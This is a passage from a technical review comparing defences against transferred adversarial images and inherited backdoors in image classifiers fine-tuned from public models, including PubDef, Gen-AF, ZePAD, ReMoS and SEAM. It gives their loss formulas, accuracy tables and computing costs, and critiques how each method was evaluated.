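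CARTL tries to improve this trade-off at both stages of training. During adversarial pre-training, it penalises the distance between the features of a clean image and those of its altered copy, measured at the last layer that will be frozen. During fine-tuning, it limits how much each trainable layer can enlarge a difference in its input. Ten layers that each enlarge a difference up to 1.5 times could together enlarge it almost 58 times. If no layer enlarges a difference, a small difference in the frozen features stays small.

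Chen and colleagues report that the method improved inherited robustness by up to about 28% at the same clean accuracy. It needs no attack steps during fine-tuning, but the model's publisher must apply the extra penalty during pre-training, because a developer who downloads a finished model cannot add it.

Their finding about batch normalisation layers, which rescale the values in each channel using stored averages and a learned scale and offset, is easier for such a developer to use. Freezing the learned scale and offset during fine-tuning raised robustness with a negligible loss of clean accuracy. Freezing the stored averages as well lowered clean accuracy.

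### Training on images made with public models

Robust public weights are not available for every network. A developer can instead use adversarial training but aim it at the attacker who has only public models. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PubDef*, do this by training on images that fool public models, with their correct labels. The loss is

L(f(x), y) + Σᵢ πᵢ L(f(xᵢ), y)

where xᵢ is a copy of the image x altered by attack i, and πᵢ is the weight given to that attack. The altered images depend only on public models, whose weights never change, so the developer can make them once and reuse them.

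Sitawarin and colleagues collected 24 public models for each dataset and combined them with 11 attack methods, giving 264 attacks. They trained PubDef on only three or four of these attacks, all using PGD. The source models had been trained normally, adversarially, or to withstand image corruption such as blur and noise. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under the most damaging of the 264 attacks.

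| Dataset | No defence | Best standard adversarial training | PubDef |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3% / 0.0% | 85.3% / 68.8% | 96.1% / 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5% / 0.0% | 68.8% / 32.8% | 76.2% / 50.8% |
| ImageNet | 80.4% / 0.0% | 63.0% / 36.2% | 78.6% / 63.0% |

PubDef did better than standard adversarial training on both measures and all three datasets. It also worked well against attacks not used in training. Its accuracy under the worst of all 264 attacks was lower than under the training attacks by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10, 1.8 on CIFAR-100 and 7.6 on ImageNet. The variety of source models mattered more than their number. On CIFAR-10, leaving out the model trained to withstand image corruption lowered accuracy under attack by 31.7 points, while training on all 24 models instead of four raised it by about one point.

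PubDef's protection disappears when the attacker has the classifier's own weights. White-box PGD reduced its accuracy to 0%, in line with Mądry and colleagues' warning about images crafted on other networks. An attack using 1,000 queries reduced its accuracy to 8.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 67.3% for standard adversarial training. Adding random noise to the inputs, an existing defence against query-based attacks, raised PubDef to 79.8% and standard adversarial training to 78.9%.

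PubDef also takes less computation than standard adversarial training. If one epoch of the standard method takes time T, PubDef first takes 16T to make the altered images and then 0.2T per training epoch, so a 50-epoch run takes 26T instead of 50T. Each PubDef update uses one clean and one altered batch, so ordinary training, which uses only clean batches, should take about 0.1T per epoch. Over 50 epochs, PubDef would therefore take roughly five times as long as ordinary training.

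### The missing control in the Renofeation experiment

PubDef shows that adversarial training, like Renofeation, can be designed for attacks that come from a public model. It is unclear whether Chin and colleagues used the public model to generate their adversarial training images. If they didn't, their experiment changed both the type of defence and whether it was designed for attacks from that model.

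A fair control would fine-tune from the pre-trained weights on clean images and on images altered to raise the activations of various neurons in the public model. For Stanford Dogs, making four altered copies of each of the 12,000 training images, with 40 attack steps per copy, would take 30,000 pairs of forward and backward passes in batches of 64. Fine-tuning for 30,000 updates, each using one clean and one altered batch, would take another 60,000. The total would be 90,000, compared with 120,000 for Renofeation.

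If this control had an attack success rate near 7%, most of Renofeation's lead would come from knowing the source of the attack. A rate above 30% would suggest that the random start itself helps. The test attacks would have to include neurons and layers that were not attacked during training, since a classifier could learn to resist attacks on one neuron and remain vulnerable to attacks on others.

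PubDef's results do not show whether it would protect a fine-tuned classifier. Its public models had the same labels as the private classifier, so the attacker could use the correct label directly. A dog classifier built from a public ImageNet model has different labels from that model but may share its weights.

### Gen-AF's two stages

Gen-AF, the method of *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*, comes closer to the situation of a developer with a private task. It starts from public encoders, which are feature extractors trained without labels, and defends against universal patterns such as AdvEncoder's. It works as follows:

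1. Run PGD on the starting network to make an altered copy of every training image.
2. Train the encoder and the classifier on the altered copies with their correct labels, plus a feature term.
3. Disturb the weights of one layer at a time and measure how much the loss on altered images rises.
4. Freeze the layers where it rises most, and fine-tune the least sensitive 20% on clean images.

According to the published algorithm, the altered images in step 1 of Gen-AF come from the public encoder before any fine-tuning. An epoch of Gen-AF took 21 seconds, compared with 61 for adversarial fine-tuning with the TRADES loss. Its speed may be due to how it sources the altered images, which resembles PubDef's approach.

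The feature term describes the relative position of each pair of images i and j by a number between 0 and 1, based on the distance between their features. If cᵢⱼ is this number for the clean images and aᵢⱼ is the number for their altered copies, the term adds up

cᵢⱼ ln(cᵢⱼ / aᵢⱼ) + (1 − cᵢⱼ) ln((1 − cᵢⱼ) / (1 − aᵢⱼ))

over all pairs. A pair with 0.3 before the attack and 0.1 after it contributes about 0.15, and a pair whose relative position is unchanged contributes nothing. DELTA's penalty compares two networks on the same image, whereas this one compares clean and altered images in the same network. It rewards stability without tying the classifier to the public model's features.

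Adversarial fine-tuning worked only when the encoder's learning rate was low enough to leave most of the public encoder unchanged. With an encoder pre-trained by SimCLR, a method that learns from unlabelled images, the first stage reached 77.8% clean accuracy on STL10 at learning rates of 0.0001 for the encoder and 0.005 for the classifier. Raising the encoder's rate to 0.01 reduced accuracy to 24.5%.

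### What Gen-AF costs in clean accuracy

The earlier figures for Gen-AF's loss of clean accuracy come from *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, which introduces the rival method ZePAD. The figures compare classifiers built on different encoders. In Gen-AF's own results, 81.99% is the clean accuracy of an undefended classifier built on a CIFAR-10 encoder, and 68.69% is that of a defended classifier built on an ImageNet encoder.

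With matching encoders, Gen-AF raised clean accuracy on this dataset from 62.81% to 68.69% (ImageNet) and from 81.99% to 82.14% (CIFAR-10). The earlier estimate that Gen-AF is worthwhile only when an attacker alters more than about a third of the images relied on figures from mismatched encoders, so it does not hold.

With the same ImageNet encoder, Gen-AF raised clean accuracy on four of six datasets but lowered it from 69.55% to 64.24% on images of house numbers. The largest gain, from 59.96% to 90.79% on a dataset of ten kinds of animal, seems too large to come from adversarial training. The undefended classifier was probably weak, perhaps because its encoder stayed frozen, and ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network might have produced much of the gain.

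### ZePAD's three encoders

ZePAD runs three encoders side by side, each with its own classification layers. Two are public encoders pre-trained by different methods, which the developer fine-tunes adversarially. The developer trains the third privately, on clean images only.

The loss for the two public encoders is the cross-entropy on altered images plus 20 times a feature term of the same form as Gen-AF's. A noise generator produces the altered images. AdvEncoder also uses this kind of tool, so a test against AdvEncoder may be similar to the encoders' training.

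To combine the three predictions, ZePAD takes the highest class probability m from each branch and computes a confidence value

c = m × e^(3(m − 0.5))

It then averages the predictions, weighting each branch by its share of the total confidence. The private encoder should be less confident on altered images, which it wasn't trained on. If its highest probability is 0.5 and the other two branches each have a highest probability of 0.9, it gets about 8% of the weight and the others get 46% each.

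The confidence rule contributes little. In a test on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 77.74% with the rule and 75.84% with a plain average. Another test on the animal dataset shows that most of the benefit comes from the encoders.

| Version of ZePAD | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended public encoder | 85.01% | 35.46% |
| Three encoders, no adversarial fine-tuning | 90.84% | 59.40% |
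| Without the private encoder | 84.51% | 72.47% |
| Full method | 91.66% | 74.71% |

ZePAD combines dissimilarity and stability, with different networks supplying each. Using three encoders without any adversarial fine-tuning gained 24 points under attack. An image that fools one public encoder often fails to fool another with different weights, and the same principle protects a re-trained classifier. Adversarial fine-tuning added another 15 points.

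### ZePAD's results and running costs

ZePAD is designed to let a developer fine-tune the encoders once and reuse them for several tasks. The next table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under AdvEncoder, averaged over 11 public encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10.

| New task | No defence | Tuned on the new task | Tuned on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 | 82.6% / 52.0% | 82.5% / 73.1% | 84.9% / 73.2% |
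| Traffic signs | 79.2% / 17.2% | 94.5% / 74.9% | 83.3% / 55.0% |
| House numbers | 66.4% / 13.1% | 94.6% / 87.0% | 77.1% / 59.5% |

Reuse works well for STL10, whose everyday objects and animals resemble those of CIFAR-10. For traffic signs and house numbers, it lowers accuracy under attack by 20 and 27 points respectively. Much of the gain in clean accuracy also disappears, so the gain came largely from training encoders on the new images.

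The claim of "zero sacrifice" also depends on the baseline. In a further test, the attacker knew both public encoders, and the undefended classifiers appear to have used both as well. Compared with these stronger baselines, ZePAD's clean accuracy was 1.9 points lower on CIFAR-10, 0.6 lower on STL10 and 0.5 lower on a set of 20 ImageNet classes. ZePAD still greatly improved accuracy under attack, from 14.2% to 80.1% on CIFAR-10.

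The attacker had only the public versions of the encoders, although this test is called "white-box". An attacker with the fine-tuned weights and the private encoder could run PGD on the combined prediction and take the confidence rule into account. Even without this access, raising the limit on the attacker's changes from 10 to 16 levels lowered accuracy from 79.5% to 57.8%.

Running three ResNet-18 encoders takes about three times the arithmetic of running one. On a fast graphics card, the time for a batch of 256 small images rose by only 32%, from 0.054 to 0.071 seconds, while memory use rose from 67 to 157 megabytes. A phone or a camera has less spare capacity, so the processing time there could come closer to tripling. Renofeation adds no computation when the classifier runs. ZePAD's training also involves two adversarial fine-tuning runs and one private encoder, but this work can be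 shared across several tasks if the encoders are reused.

On STL10, ZePAD can be compared directly with other methods that start from the same ImageNet encoder and are tested against the same attack. The last column divides accuracy under attack by clean accuracy, which approximates the share of correct answers that stay correct under attack.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Under AdvEncoder | Correct answers kept |
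|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.1% | 46.2% | 70% |
| PGD adversarial training | 22.2% | 19.0% | 86% |
| TRADES | 50.8% | 50.7% | nearly 100% |
| Gen-AF | 68.7% | 62.3% | 91% |
| ZePAD | 82.1% | 73.3% | 89% |

ZePAD is 11 points more accurate than Gen-AF under attack because its clean accuracy is higher. When attacked, it keeps a slightly smaller share of its correct answers than Gen-AF does. TRADES has the lowest attack success rate but is less accurate under attack than both. PGD adversarial training did poorly, which fits the difficulty that Ngnawé and colleagues found with non-robust starting weights.

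### Resetting the weights that the task does not need

Renofeation discards all the inherited weights, including those that a dog or bird classifier could use. Zhang and colleagues designed ReMoS to discard fewer. They took the idea from program slicing, in which a developer keeps only the lines of a borrowed program that affect the result of interest. Removing the unused lines also removes any bugs in them that an attacker could exploit.

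ReMoS runs the new training images through the public model and counts how often each neuron is active. It uses these counts to estimate each weight's relevance to the new task, and combines the estimate with the weight's size, which indicates its importance in the public model. It then resets the weights that seem irrelevant, keeps the rest, and fine-tunes the whole network. The extra computation is small, about 188 batches for Stanford Dogs compared with 30,000 fine-tuning updates.

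For image classifiers, ReMoS reduced inherited vulnerability to adversarial images by 63% to 78%, with a loss of less than 2% in accuracy. The attack on the penultimate layer had a mean success rate of 58.01% in one of the paper's summaries. If the reduction is relative to that figure, between 13% and 21% of attacks still succeeded. ReMoS also reduced inherited backdoors by 86%. A backdoor is a hidden response that someone deliberately trained into the public model, such as a wrong label whenever a certain mark appears in the picture.

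Qi and colleagues argue that counting active neurons is an unreliable way to find relevant weights, so methods that rely on it remove too few. Their tool, SEAM, searches for a mask that marks each weight as kept or removed. It minimises

cross-entropy on the new task + α × share of weights kept

with α set to 1. A mask that keeps every weight and has a cross-entropy of 0.30 scores 1.30. One that keeps 10% of the weights with a cross-entropy of 0.45 scores 0.55, so the search prefers it despite the slightly worse predictions. The search follows gradients, because a network with L weights has 2ᴸ possible masks.

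SEAM kept 10.11% of the weights on average, and classifiers fine-tuned from the reduced models inherited 57% fewer defects than those fine-tuned from the full ones. With software that skips zero weights, the smaller networks also took 42.41% less time to classify an image. ZePAD, by contrast, gets its protection by running more networks.

Both tools keep weights that are relevant to the new task, along with any weaknesses an attacker could use. For example, weights that detect fur or feathers stay because they help classify dogs or birds. An attack on a neuron that responds to fur may therefore still work after the reset, even if an attack on one that mainly responds to trucks fails. An attacker who knows the task could target neurons that are likely to be kept, and a test on a single fixed neuron would miss this.

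### Which results match Renofeation's test

ReMoS is the closest comparison to Renofeation, because Zhang and colleagues assume essentially the same attacker and use the same kind of attack on the same five datasets. On the published averages, Renofeation has the lower attack success rate, at 4% to 7%, but its classifiers trained for four times as many updates as those in the ReMoS study. ReMoS keeps the speed of fine-tuning and may suit datasets like Stanford Dogs, where Renofeation lost more than six points of clean accuracy.

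SEAM addresses the same weakness, but its 57% is an average over its own set of networks and datasets, so it cannot be ranked against the 63% to 78% of ReMoS without a common test. Gen-AF and ZePAD also assume that the attacker has the public weights, but their attacker adds a universal pattern to every image. Their attack success rate includes any change from the classifier's label for the clean image, even if that label was wrong, whereas Chin and colleagues count only images that the classifier first labels correctly.

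The white-box figures for frozen robust extractors and CARTL come from a harder test than ZePAD's. The frozen robust extractor's 22.7% on CIFAR-10 was measured against an attacker with the finished classifier, whereas ZePAD's 80.1% was measured against an attacker without it. This access can make a large difference. PubDef has 88.6% accuracy against attacks from public models but 0% against PGD on its own weights.
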